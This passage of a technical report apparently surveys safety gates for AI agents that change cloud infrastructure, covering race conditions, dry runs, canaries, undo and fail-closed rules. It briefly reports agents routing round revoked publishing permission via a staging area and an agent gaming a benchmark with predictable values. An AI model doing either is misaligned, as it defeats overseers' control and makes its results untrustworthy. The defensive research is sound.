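The original study used a simulator. A later revision added the same operations on the PostgreSQL database, with a script that made the competing change at the worst moment. Each method handled 3,520 decisions, of which 1,600 involved a harmful change, 1,600 a harmless one, and 320 none.

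| Method | Unsafe writes, all decisions | Harmless changes blocked | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Check, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Global epoch | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| Version number | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Write-time predicate | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |
| Row lock | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |

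The 45.5% consists of all 1,600 harmful changes, so a separate check gave no protection against changes with this timing. The other methods add negligible time compared with the seconds an agent takes to respond.

The 80% figure reflects the researchers' choice of cases. Of the 1,600 harmless changes, 1,280 altered the record that the agent had read and 320 altered something else. The version check blocked all of the first group and none of the second. On a live system, its rate of false blocks would depend on how often people and programs make irrelevant edits to the same record. A storage volume's record might change every night if it includes the time of the last backup, but might not change for years if it includes only the volume's size and owner.

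A separate test used random timing, with up to 16 programs writing in the background and a pause of up to 0.3 seconds between the agent's read and its write. At the highest load, as the share of harmless background writes rose from 10% to 70%, the version check's false blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts. With 70% harmless writes, the predicate safely completed 77.8% of attempts, the version check 33.5% and the epoch 3.5%. Even on a quiet system, where a single background program wrote between the agent's read and write in 0.2% of attempts, the epoch blocked 92.5% of all attempts because unrelated setup work also changed the counter.

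Random timing also made the separate check look much better. With 16 background programs, a 0.3-second pause and 10% harmless writes, unchecked writes were unsafe in 66% of attempts. When the check was repeated just before the write, the unsafe rate never exceeded 0.2% in any setting. An operator whose provider offers no conditional writes should therefore still recheck at the last moment, although the AWS outage shows that even a rare race can be very damaging.

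### Who supplies the version number

The version check in the table used the version number that the surrounding software recorded when it served the agent's read. Zheng and colleagues also tested a check that used the number the agent wrote in its proposal, which is a natural design if the agent fills in every argument of the tool call.

The test used 3,456 proposals, 1,152 from each of three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B), and replayed the same proposals under each method. With the agent's number, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, compared with none for the recorded number.

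All of the unsafe writes came from Phi-4-mini, which gave a different version number from the one it had read in 43.7% of its proposals. Suppose the agent reads version 17 but gives 18 in its proposal. If someone then revokes the approval, the record moves to version 18, the numbers match and the write goes through. Phi-4-mini's rate of unsafe writes was 14.7%. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-3B, had a similar rate in a separate test, and a rate of 31.7% when the researchers collected its proposals again on different hardware. Larger models probably copy numbers more reliably. The two tested, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, had rates of 1.1% and 0.1%. Even that risk is unnecessary, since the software already has the right number and can attach it to the write.

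### Conditions that nobody wrote

The predicate's perfect score holds only for the conditions in its rules. Zheng and colleagues wrote both the rules and the separate checker that judged the results, so both may miss the same problems. When they removed the clause about current permission, the predicate allowed every action whose permission had changed between the check and the action. The same happened when the predicate read permission from an outdated cache.

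They also tried five hazards that the rules didn't mention:

- a new reference to a file that the agent was about to delete
- an approval that had expired
- a newer snapshot that someone had already promoted
- a credential change already in progress
- a worker quota with nothing left in it

The predicate allowed all five in all 20 trials of each. The version check blocked three of them, because the expired approval, the newer snapshot and the credential change all altered the record that the agent had read. The version check doesn't depend on why a change matters, so it can catch hazards that the designer forgot, but it also produces false blocks.

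A compromise would be to list the fields that can change harmlessly, such as the audit field, and block the action if any other field has changed. As with default deny, a forgotten field would then cause a false block instead of a missed violation. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this version, and it wouldn't have caught the new reference or the exhausted quota, because both were stored in other tables and didn't change the record's version. The global epoch didn't change either, because the test system's counter didn't include those tables.

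### Facts in other tables and other services

The new reference is the quarterly accounting job from the volume example. The SQL statement above leaves out the "referenced" rule because jobs and recovery plans have their own tables. The obvious fix is to require that no row in those tables refers to the volume. Zheng and colleagues tested this fix, and a stricter one, on the deletion of an unused file, running 100 trials of each combination.

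| Rule for deletion | Unsafe deletions: reference already saved | Unsafe deletions: reference being saved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| File's own record only | 100% | 100% | 2.10 ms |
| Plus a search for references | 0% | 100% | 2.11 ms |
| Lock first, then search | 0% | 0% | 2.31 ms |

A simple search for references to a file before deleting it can miss one that another program is saving at the same time. The database may run the search on a snapshot of the data taken when the deletion statement began, before the other program had finished saving its reference. The search then finds nothing, the deletion goes ahead, and the new reference points to a deleted file.

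The stricter repair makes both programs lock the file's record before they do anything else. If the other program gets there first, the deletion waits, then runs its search as a new statement and finds the reference. For volume B, the transaction would look like this:

```sql
BEGIN;

SELECT id FROM volumes
WHERE  id = 'vol-B'
FOR UPDATE;

UPDATE volumes
SET    status = 'deleted'
WHERE  id = 'vol-B'
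  -- the earlier conditions, and:
  AND  NOT EXISTS (
         SELECT 1 FROM volume_references
         WHERE  volume_id = 'vol-B'
       );

COMMIT;
```

The extra fifth of a millisecond matters less than the coordination required. Every program that can create a reference, including the accounting team's scheduler, has to use the same database and take the same lock. If any program skips the lock, the race can occur again.

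Permission is often stored in a separate service, so no database transaction can cover both the approval and the volume. Zheng and colleagues modelled this by checking permission with an authorization service, then making a conditional write without the permission clause. When the script revoked permission between the two steps, the write still went through, which made 9.1% of all scripted decisions unsafe. With random timing, at most 0.5% of decisions were unsafe.

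*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proposes a remedy for cases where different services own the approval and the resource. The approval service issues a single-use reservation that expires and covers one exact effect, and the service that makes the change uses up the reservation in the same step as the write. For the volume, the reservation would specify only "delete vol-A". The approval service would have to keep the approval valid until the reservation was used or expired, so a revocation made in the meantime might not take effect until then. A short expiry limits that delay but blocks more changes when the write is slow.

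A version check on the volume can't replace the reservation, because revoking an approval in another service doesn't change the volume's record. In one of the paper's tests, coding agents weren't told when they lost permission to publish. After 11 of 12 such revocations, they published to a staging area they had separate permission to use, so an exact check at the write didn't necessarily stop their work.

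### Confidence and retries

Running these checks only when the agent reports low confidence would be unreliable, because confidence did little to separate safe proposals from unsafe ones in tests by Zheng and colleagues. They had every model output its confidence with each proposal and measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe proposal gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. The models scored between 0.40 and 0.57, and random guessing would score 0.5. In the main comparison, 87% of proposals had confidence in the top tenth of the scale.

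The two larger models scored 0.49 and 0.53, and better models probably won't score much higher. When the change happens after the agent's last read, or an outdated copy of the data hides it, the agent has the same information in the safe case and the unsafe case. A more capable model might learn that some kinds of record change often, but it can't tell from the old data whether a particular record has changed.

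Agents can make better use of information that arrives after a block. The researchers gave four small models different messages about the block in 1,839 cases where a change had made the action unsafe, so no retry could be right. They counted how often the models proposed the same unsafe action again.

| Message after the block | Unsafe retries, all models | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the state | 48.2% | 96.5% |
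| Version changed, with the current state | 26.6% | 86.7% |
| A precondition failed, with the current state | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| The condition that failed and its current value | 1.6% | 4.6% |

Most of the drop in retries came from giving the current state and saying that a precondition had failed. Naming the exact condition reduced retries by another 3.6 points (95% interval 1.3 to 5.9), less than the five points the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest difference that would matter. Models of this size may also be more sensitive to wording than current large models.

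A version check alone can show only that the version changed, for example from 17 to 18. The predicate can give a more useful message, such as "blocked: `attached_to` must be empty, but is now machine-42", if the software looks up which condition failed. The gate evaluates the retry in either case, so a poor message mostly leads to extra requests, unless the agent looks for another way to make the same deletion.

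## Dry runs, simulation and undo

A check made at the moment of deletion can confirm that the facts that justified it are still true, but it can't show what the deletion will do. An operator can predict the effect by calculating it, or by trying the change on a copy or a small part of the system. If the prediction is wrong, the operator can sometimes undo the change.

This table orders the common forms of rehearsal by how much of the real system they run, starting with the least.

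| Rehearsal | What goes in | What comes out | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed difference | Wanted configuration, current state | List of resources to create, change or delete | Values assigned later, users outside the configuration |
| Server-side dry run | The actual request | The object the server would store, or an error | What other programs do after the write |
| Model-based verification | Configuration files of a whole network | Predicted routes, cases that break a rule | Behaviour missing from the model |
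| Emulation | The same files and the devices' own software | Routes that this software computes | Hardware faults, production load, exact timing |
| Shadow running | A copy of live traffic | Answers that nobody uses | What happens when someone acts on the answers |
| Canary | A small share of live traffic | Real errors and delays | Rare events, problems that need full load |

### Plans and server-side dry runs

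According to *terraform plan command*, a reference page from Terraform's developer, HashiCorp, the `plan` command reads the current state of existing resources, compares it with the written configuration, and lists the changes that would make the two match. This exposes deletions that are easy to miss in small edits, such as switching a machine from "standard" to "spot".

Terraform also produces this list in a machine-readable form, so a gate can read it. The gate can then enforce a rule such as "an agent's plan may destroy at most one resource" by counting the resources the plan would destroy.

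Some values don't exist until the change happens. In a sample plan from HashiCorp, the identifier of a new resource appears as "(known after apply)". A rule that depends on such a value, for example that a new server's address must be in a private range, can't be checked at this stage. The gate has to either block the change or check the value after the resource is created.

The gate also has to approve the same plan that Terraform will carry out. By default, `plan` only prints a preview, and a later `apply` computes a new plan. HashiCorp warns that other changes made in between can alter what `apply` does, which is another check-to-use race. If the operator saves the plan to a file, `apply` can execute it, so an approval should refer to that file. The file may contain passwords in plain text, so anyone who keeps it as evidence has to protect it.

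Some Terraform options can also make a dry run less reliable. With `-refresh=false`, Terraform doesn't check the current state of the live resources before planning, so it misses changes that people made outside Terraform. With `-target`, it plans for only part of the configuration. The gate should set these options itself, because an agent could otherwise shorten the list of changes, even by accident.

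A Kubernetes dry run exercises more of the real system, because the client sends the actual request to the server with the parameter `dryRun=All`. The server fills in default values, runs the admission checks and validates the result, but stores nothing. It returns the object it would have stored, or an error. Kubernetes supports this for creations, updates and deletions. The admission checks include any gating policies, so an agent can find out whether those policies would reject a change before making it.

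Admission checks can have side effects. *KEP-576*, the design proposal for Kubernetes' dry-run feature, gives the quota check as a possible example. A careless implementation might deduct a server from the team's quota during a dry run. Kubernetes rejects a dry run if it would trigger a check that has side effects and doesn't support dry runs. The names, timestamps, identifiers and network addresses that a dry run returns may also differ from those in the real run.

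Kubernetes requires the same authorization for a dry run as for the real request, so an agent that is allowed to do a dry run of a deletion can also delete the resource. To allow only dry runs, a designer needs to put a program between the agent and Kubernetes. The program holds the permission and adds `dryRun=All` to every request the agent sends.

Most of the consequences of a Kubernetes request come after the server stores it. Programs called controllers detect the new record and start or stop things until the system matches it. A dry run stores no record, so the controllers don't act. The documentation of Knative, a system for running services on Kubernetes, explains that no programs start and the server contacts no external systems. A request to run a program with a misspelled name can therefore pass the dry run and fail when a machine tries to download the program. Likewise, a dry run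 of deleting a Kubernetes storage claim covers only the claim's record, but in many clusters a controller responds to the real deletion by destroying the disk behind the claim.

### One resource removed

Suppose a billing job attaches the idle 500-gigabyte volume on the first day of each month, reads last month's records and detaches it again. On 31 October, nothing has read the volume for thirty days. The agent removes the volume from the Terraform configuration and requests a plan, which ends with this line:

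```
Plan: 0 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The plan is correct. Terraform destroys one resource and changes nothing else. On 1 November the billing job tries to attach the volume and fails.

Terraform could have revealed the problem if the job had been in the same configuration and had referred to the volume. Removing the volume would then have left a broken reference, and the plan would have failed. But if the job is a script on another team's server, Terraform has no record of it. A server-side dry run and the gate's "referenced" rule have the same limitation, so passing all three checks adds little evidence that no such job exists.

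### Verifying and emulating networks

A rehearsal of a network change has to cover many routers, because changing one can alter the routes that many others use. Batfish, an open-source tool, reads the configuration files of all the routers and calculates the routes they should produce. An operator can use it to check whether any machine on the guest network could reach the database after a change. If one could, Batfish gives an example of a packet that gets through. It covers every packet that its model allows, which no test with real traffic could do.

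Batfish's predictions depend on its model of how routers interpret their configuration files. If a manufacturer's software has a bug, or treats an ambiguous setting differently from the model, the real network may route packets differently than Batfish predicted. CrystalNet, a system developed at Microsoft, reduces this gap by running the manufacturers' own router software on virtual machines connected like the production network, so bugs in that software can appear during the dry run. CrystalNet still uses simple stand-ins for the networks outside its boundary, and its virtual machines don't reproduce the speed or faults of the physical hardware.

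Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, give a general account of such gaps. They write a successful check as

$$E(P, R, M) = \text{pass},$$

where the evaluator $E$ tests an implementation $P$ against requirements $R$ in a model $M$ of its surroundings. Even a perfect proof leaves two gaps: $R$ may omit something people wanted, and $M$ may omit something about the real world. One of their examples is an agent that sped up a data store sixfold and passed every correctness test. The benchmark used predictable values, so the agent's program regenerated them when asked and never stored them. The requirements did not mention that the store had to keep arbitrary values, and the model contained no unpredictable ones.

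The volume deletion involved both gaps. The stated requirement was to remove one unused resource, and nobody added that every job should keep working. The model included the volume but not the job. A more faithful model would help only if someone found the job and added it. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify either gap as closed in a changing system, and they recommend using evidence from deployment to keep narrowing both. They support their argument with cases and don't estimate how often these gaps cause failures.

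### Shadow runs and canaries

In shadow running, the new version processes a copy of the live traffic while customers continue to get answers from the old one. Engineers then compare the two sets of answers. The new version must not write to shared systems during the test, or customers might be charged twice.

A learned autoscaler can also do a shadow run, in which it reads the live measurements and proposes a number of replicas, and the operator logs the number without applying it. A proposal of 12 replicas for a service that needs 68 would stand out in the log. But the service keeps running on the old controller's choice, so the autoscaler never receives the measurements its own decision would have produced. A shadow run therefore won't show whether the autoscaler tends to overreact to an overload it caused.

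A canary applies the change to only a small share of the system, such as 1% of requests. If errors rise, the operator routes that traffic back to the old version. A canary is more likely to reveal a fault if it handles more requests. By the same formula as for a classifier's misses, a fault that affects a fraction $q$ of requests has a chance of $1-(1-q)^n$ of appearing at least once among $n$ independent requests.

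At the service with 6,800 requests per second, a 1% canary handles 68 per second, or 40,800 in ten minutes. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has about a 98% chance of appearing at least once in that time, but it is harder to recognise. If one request in 1,000 fails anyway, the canary normally has about 41 failures in ten minutes, and the fault raises this to about 45. Random variation alone would often move the count by six, so an automatic rule would need a longer trial or a more specific signal than the total error count.

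Some faults don't appear at this scale. A new version might open twice as many database connections, which is harmless at 1% of traffic but exhausts the database at 100%. Other faults appear only after an event that doesn't occur during the trial. Google had released its new quota code region by region before the outage of June 2025, but the faulty part didn't run until a policy with blank fields arrived. A ten-minute canary on 31 October would miss the billing job for the same reason.

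An operator can imitate deleting a volume by having the cloud provider or the gate block new attachments while the data stays in place. This is useful because a deletion can't be tried on 1% of a volume first. When the billing job fails on 1 November, its owner complains and the operator lifts the restriction. The trial must last longer than the longest interval between uses, so 31 days would catch a monthly job but could miss a quarterly one. If storage costs $0.08 per gigabyte per month, keeping this volume for an extra month costs $40. The trial interrupts the job it detects, so it's unsuitable where one missed run would do serious damage.

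### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

The attachment restriction makes a good trial because it is reversible, meaning that lifting it restores the previous state. Some actions are only compensable: a second action makes up for the first but leaves a difference. A traveller who cancels a flight, for example, may still owe a fee. An irreversible action, such as sending an email that contains customers' data, has no such remedy.

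One command can belong to any of these classes, depending on the state of the system. Deleting a volume is reversible for a week if the provider can restore it unchanged during that time. If only a snapshot remains, the deletion is compensable. The operator can build a new volume from the snapshot, but it will usually have a new identifier and will lack anything written after the snapshot. If no copy survives, as when the backups are deleted with the volume, the deletion is irreversible. A gate therefore can't classify an action by its name alone, and the class can change while the agent is working.

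A reversible configuration change can still have irreversible effects. If an autoscaler cuts a service from 100 replicas to 60, an operator can restore the replicas but cannot recover the customer requests lost in the meantime.

Database researchers developed compensation for tasks too long to hold in one transaction. In a *saga*, a program splits the task into smaller transactions and pairs each one with an action that offsets it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language-model agents. Its software records every tool call in a permanent log. If a call fails, the software retries it when the cause looks temporary, then prompts a language model for an alternative. If both fail, it works back through the log and compensates the completed calls, starting with those that depend on others. For example, if the car booking for a trip can't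 be completed, the software cancels the hotel and the flight.

To do this, RAC must identify the tool that offsets each action and find that tool's inputs, such as the flight's confirmation number. It checks the original tool's description first, then the developer's definitions, and finally queries a language model. If it finds no compensating tool, it treats the original tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption. It would be dangerous for infrastructure, because `delete_volume` is harmful and unlikely to have an opposite, so RAC would skip it during the rollback.

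A compensation can also fail. In RAC's published procedure, a failure stops the rollback and produces an error report, so earlier steps may not be undone. On difficult tasks, RAC reduced time and token use by a factor of 1.5 to 8 compared with recovery planned by a language model. This comparison doesn't measure how completely a rollback would restore a cloud account.

### The no-regression rule in STRATUS

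*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of language-model agents that repair failures in cloud services without human help. The agents may not take any action that can't be undone. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, a third plans and carries out the repair, and a fourth undoes repairs that don't work. The first two have read-only access. The repair agent also has instructions to dry-run its commands where possible.

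The safety rule, called *transactional no-regression*, uses a score for how badly the service is doing:

$$\mu(s) = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L.$$

Here $A$ is the number of alerts, $V$ the number of broken service agreements and $L$ the number of unhealthy machines, each with a positive weight. A complete crash scores infinity. The repair agent records the state $s_{\text{pre}}$, runs its commands and measures the new state $s_{\text{post}}$. STRATUS keeps the repair if

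$$\mu(s_{\text{post}}) \le \mu(s_{\text{pre}})$$

and otherwise restores the recorded state.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- Only one agent writes at a time.
- Undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- A repair contains at most a fixed number of commands (20 in the implementation).

From these, Chen and colleagues prove that the score after each completed or undone repair never exceeds the starting score. Under the rule above, a kept repair can't raise the score, and undoing a repair restores the previous score. The same argument applies to each subsequent repair, so the result holds for any number of repairs.

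The proof allows the score to rise during a repair. In one of the paper's examples, installing a bad program version raises the score from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. The other agents don't see the intermediate states, but customers do. The limit on the number of commands keeps this period short only if each command runs quickly.

The proof also assumes the service doesn't change while the agents are only reading. A real failure can get worse on its own in that time, and the lock doesn't stop engineers or ordinary autoscalers from making changes. If a person changes a setting during a repair, restoring the old state might erase that change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that STRATUS doesn't handle concurrent writes by agents, and that perfect undo remains difficult where applications keep their own state or interact with external systems.

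The score doesn't protect the idle volume. Deleting it on 31 October triggers no alert, so the score stays the same and the rule keeps the deletion. The second assumption protects the data. STRATUS rejects a destructive action that it can't undo, or converts it into one it can. For instance, when the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume. The billing job would still fail on 1 November, but someone could restore the data.

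The current version of the undo agent records each change on a stack with the state before it, then restores those states in reverse order without making any decisions. This suits Kubernetes, where controllers move the system towards whatever state is recorded.

### What the STRATUS benchmarks measured

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on two sets of simulated cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench. STRATUS repaired 9 of 13 failures in AIOpsLab, where the next-best agent repaired 6. It repaired 9 of 18 (50%) in ITBench, where the benchmark's own agent repaired 9.2%.

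To measure how much undo contributed, the researchers repeated the AIOpsLab test with parts of the system removed. With one attempt per failure, STRATUS repaired 2 of 13. When it could retry but not undo the previous attempt, it repaired 3. With undo before each retry, it repaired 9. Thirteen failures is a small sample, but the difference is large and has a plausible cause, since a bad repair makes the next one harder. STRATUS's first plans also did worse than the rival agent, so better first guesses can't explain its lead. STRATUS took longer, at about 14 minutes per failure compared with under four for the rival.

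The ITBench result is much weaker. Eight of STRATUS's nine successes came from restarting programs one at a time, which worked because the benchmark's fault injector didn't recognise a restarted program and stopped causing the fault. According to the paper, this may not work on real faults that persist after a restart, such as a wrong setting.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, object that STRATUS "tightly couples reasoning with execution", which they link to safety problems and unreliable behaviour over long tasks. They make the objection in one sentence of a paper about a competing system and don't test it experimentally. It applies only to the repair agent, since the detection and diagnosis agents can't write to the system. The repair agent plans the change, runs the commands and, in the formal description, also evaluates whether to keep the result. If a model does that evaluation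 instead of ordinary code, the guarantee depends on the model calculating correctly and reporting the result accurately.

AOI splits these jobs among three agents. One chooses what to do but can't run commands, a second runs read-only commands, and a third makes changes from a fixed list of permitted commands. In its best of five attempts, AOI solved 66.3% of AIOpsLab's 86 tasks, compared with 41.9% for the previous leader. Most of those tasks involve detection or diagnosis, and the systems differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't show that the split made repairs safer. An operator could use AOI's separation before a change and STRATUS's undo after it.

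### Repairs on a live test system

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on STRATUS, built a harder benchmark called *SREGym*. It runs real applications on Kubernetes and damages them in 90 ways, including wrong settings, failing disks and overloads that continue after their cause has gone. It hides the fault injector from the agent and can add noise, meaning brief, unrelated disturbances that clear up by themselves.

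The agent first submits a diagnosis, which a language model grades against a nine-question checklist. The grader agreed with a human expert 95% of the time on a sample of 100 diagnoses. The agent then submits its repair, and a program checks whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy, using signs such as the share of customer requests that succeed. Each agent tried every problem three times.

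| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, no noise / noise | Successful repair, no noise / noise | Both, no noise / noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |

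Without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired the most failures, which Clark and colleagues attribute to undo and retry. With noise, its repair rate fell by 17 points, while Claude Code's rate with the same model hardly changed. The no-regression rule may be partly responsible, because if an unrelated alert appears just after a good repair, the score rises and the rule undoes the repair. A gate could measure the score several times before deciding, but a bad repair would stay in place longer.

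When the diagnosis was wrong, the agents still repaired between 22% and 62% of failures, depending on the agent and the noise. Some recognised a familiar symptom and applied a familiar remedy, while others kept trying until something worked. Without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. On a live service, those extra attempts are extra writes that a gate would have to check and might have to reverse.

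The gap between diagnosis and repair was even wider on the 13 problems with new kinds of failure. Without noise, Claude Code repaired 74% of them, about the same as on problems from older benchmarks, but the share it both diagnosed and repaired fell from 61% to 28%. Codex's repair rate fell from 67% to 41%. On a problem with a failing disk, every run of STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application, and none proposed checking the disk. A repair based on that diagnosis may pass the test but leave a disk that will fail again.

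Success in SREGym is good evidence that an agent can use real operations tools to restore a running service, but weaker evidence that it can do so without causing harm. The final test checks the target fault and the health of the service, so an agent could delete an idle volume during a repair and still pass. The test system also has no monthly billing job, no other team making changes, and no customers who could lose data. To get evidence on these points, an operator would need to record every write in the benchmark and compare the whole system before and after, including unused resources.

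The wider research offers little evidence from production systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (Balasubramanian, 2026) maps studies of reliability and scalability in cloud and related systems. Of the 1,003 studies whose abstracts showed how the work was tested, 66% used prototypes or testbeds, 18% used simulations, and 16% used production data or deployments. These percentages are approximate because a language model applied the author's criteria to the abstracts, without a second reviewer.

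A company could run a repair agent in shadow mode on its own incidents and compare the agent's proposals with what the engineers did. This would test the agent on real failures without risking real changes, but it would only test the first proposal, because the agent couldn't see whether that proposal had worked. The test would therefore miss later attempts, which produced most of STRATUS's repairs on AIOpsLab.

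## Refusing when a precondition cannot be verified

A dry run can time out, a storage service can stop responding, and a field can be empty because the program that fills it has crashed. In each case the gate lacks a fact it needs to apply its rule. If the snapshot service is down when an agent proposes to delete the idle volume, the gate can't check whether a copy of the data exists, but it still has to return a verdict.

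### True, false and unknown

A gate can represent a missing fact by giving each precondition one of three findings: true, false or unknown. The logician Stephen Kleene worked out how to combine such findings in 1938. With 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for unknown, his rules are

$$x \text{ and } y = \min(x,y), \qquad x \text{ or } y = \max(x,y), \qquad \text{not } x = 1-x.$$

A deletion needs all its preconditions, so the combined finding is the lowest one. Here is volume A, which the gate allowed the agent to delete earlier, in three situations:

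| Precondition | All services up | Snapshot service down | Snapshot service down, volume attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted by the owner | true | true | true |
| Not attached | true | true | false |
| Not referenced | true | true | true |
| Surviving copy | true | unknown | unknown |
| No hold or retention date | true | true | true |
| Combined | true | unknown | false |

In the last column, the gate can reject the deletion without waiting for the snapshot service, because no answer from that service could change the result. An unknown value can also be irrelevant in an "or" condition. For example, if deletion is acceptable when nobody needs the data or a copy survives, a confirmed copy is enough, even if it is unknown whether anyone needs the data.

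The gate may refuse in both the second and third situations, but it should give a different reason for each. The agent should drop the proposal if the reason is "attached to machine-42", and wait or look for the evidence elsewhere if the reason is "snapshot service did not answer".

SQL conditions can also be true, false or unknown, but a rule can accidentally treat missing data as meeting a condition. Most comparisons with a missing value are unknown, and a statement acts only on rows where its `WHERE` condition is true. The earlier deletion statement included `NOT legal_hold`, so a missing value in that field prevents the deletion. But it also included `attached_to IS NULL`, which is true whenever the field is empty, whether the volume is unattached or the inventory program failed to record the attachment. The designer could distinguish these cases by adding a field for the time of the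 last successful attachment check and requiring that time to be recent.

Kubernetes combines findings as in Kleene's three-valued logic when it decides whether a policy applies to a request. According to the documentation of OKD, a distribution of Kubernetes, it skips the policy if any matching condition is false and evaluates the policy if all are true. If at least one condition produces an error and none is false, the `failurePolicy` setting determines the outcome.

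### Failing closed and failing open

A gate fails closed if it blocks an action when it can't complete its check, and fails open if it allows the action. In Kubernetes, the `failurePolicy` setting determines which happens. It matters most for admission webhooks, which are separate programs that the Kubernetes server calls over the network to check a request. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the server waits up to 10 seconds for an answer by default, and an administrator can set any limit from 1 to 30 seconds. If the webhook returns an error or runs out of time, `Fail`, the default, rejects the request, and `Ignore` lets it continue.

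The setting has no effect when a webhook rejects a request. Kubernetes counts these rejections separately from those caused by a webhook failure, so an operator can distinguish a strict gate from a broken one. The counter doesn't include requests that a fail-open gate let through unchecked, because they weren't rejected.

Software that uses webhooks doesn't always keep the default. KEDA, an autoscaling project for Kubernetes, registers its checks with `Ignore`, so they fail open (*Admission Webhooks*, version 2.13). Reddy and colleagues' airline gates also fail open if their own code raises an error. Kubernetes (2022) suggests that critical controls fail closed and that less critical ones may fail open. Failing closed also prevents anyone from getting past a gate by taking it offline.

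A gate that alters requests can fail open safely if another gate checks the result. Suppose one webhook cuts any request for more than 50 servers to 50, and a later rule rejects any request still above 50. If the webhook is down, a request for 40 servers still succeeds and a request for 60 fails. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends this arrangement because a broken webhook then doesn't block requests that already comply.

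### How much risk justifies a refusal

Let $p$ be the probability that the action would do harm, given everything the gate knows. Let $H$ be the cost of that harm and $D$ the cost of delaying a safe action needlessly. Allowing the action has an expected cost of $pH$, and refusing it has an expected cost of $(1-p)D$. Refusing is cheaper when

$$pH > (1-p)D, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{D}{D+H}.$$

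With $D$ = \$2,000 and $H$ = \$500,000, the threshold is 2,000/502,000, or about 0.4%. The gate should refuse if more than about one such action in 250 would do harm. This calculation assumes that refusing a harmful action costs nothing. If the delay costs \$2,000 whether or not the action would do harm, the threshold becomes $D/H$, which is also 0.4%.

Keeping the idle 500-gigabyte volume for another month costs only \$40 at the price used earlier, so with the same possible harm the threshold falls to 0.008%, or one in about 12,500. A gate for such deletions should almost always fail closed. A reliable undo raises the threshold. If an operator could restore everything for \$5,000, a \$2,000 delay would be worthwhile only above a 29% chance of harm.

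The formula leaves out a third option, getting more evidence. Suppose $p$ is 1% in the first example. Refusing costs \$1,980 on average and allowing costs \$5,000, so a lookup that showed whether the precondition holds would be worth up to \$1,980. A second request to a storage service costs almost nothing, so the gate should try one before refusing.

Operators can often estimate $D$ but seldom know $p$. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.4%, an operator would need about 750 comparable unverified actions, none of them harmful. An operator can't reasonably collect that evidence by deleting 750 volumes with unconfirmed backups. Records from ordinary days don't help much either, because evidence isn't missing at random. The snapshot service is more likely to be down when something else has gone wrong, and snapshots are then more likely to have failed. The agent's own confidence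 can't replace this evidence, since it was nearly useless for separating safe from unsafe proposals in the tests by Zheng and colleagues.

Even so, the formula can help an operator choose between `Fail` and `Ignore` for a whole class of actions. If a refusal costs \$40 and a mistake could cost \$500,000, the choice is the same whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. If the two costs are similar, the operator needs a much better estimate of the risk, or a cheaper way to verify the fact.

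### When the gate depends on what has failed

The strongest argument against failing closed comes from outages, when evidence is hardest to get and delay costs most. Suppose an outage costs \$10,000 a minute and the agent proposes switching to a standby database. The gate can't confirm that the standby is up to date, and a person would need half an hour to check. $D$ is then \$300,000, and if $H$ remains \$500,000, the threshold rises to 37.5%. A gate set to refuse at 0.4% would block the switch even when allowing it was clearly better.

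A gate can also delay Kubernetes' automatic repairs. When machines fail, Kubernetes marks the programs on them as not ready, so load balancers send traffic elsewhere. Each of these updates may trigger a webhook. If hundreds arrive at once, the webhook may time out, and traffic keeps going to the failed machines. The Kubernetes documentation therefore advises administrators to exempt operations that respond to such incidents from these webhooks.

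Sometimes a gate blocks its own recovery. In one of Kubernetes' examples, a webhook rejects any new program without the label `env: prod`, and the webhook's own program lacks that label. When a machine running a copy of the webhook fails, Kubernetes tries to move that copy to another machine, but the webhook rejects the move. Similarly, if two webhooks check each other's programs and both go down, neither can start. An administrator can prevent this by exempting the gate's own part of the cluster, which leaves that part unprotected.

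The rules themselves may be missing. Kubernetes normally stores admission policies in the cluster's database, etcd, and *KEP-5793*, a design proposal, warns that policies may not load correctly if etcd is unavailable or corrupted. After a restart or a restore from backup, the server can begin accepting requests before anyone has recreated the policies. The gate then has no rule to evaluate, so it lets requests through instead of returning "unknown", regardless of the missing policy's `failurePolicy`.

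Kubernetes (2026) describes an experimental remedy in version 1.36. Administrators can store policies in files on the server's disk, and the server loads them before it accepts any requests. If a file is invalid, the server doesn't start. If a later edit introduces an error, the server keeps the last valid policies and logs the problem. A person can repair a bad policy by editing the file, without sending a request that the policy could block.

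However, these rules can't refer to anything stored in the cluster. A file can contain "never run more than 100 copies", but it can't look up a separate limit for each team, and it can't express the "referenced" rule for volumes for the same reason.

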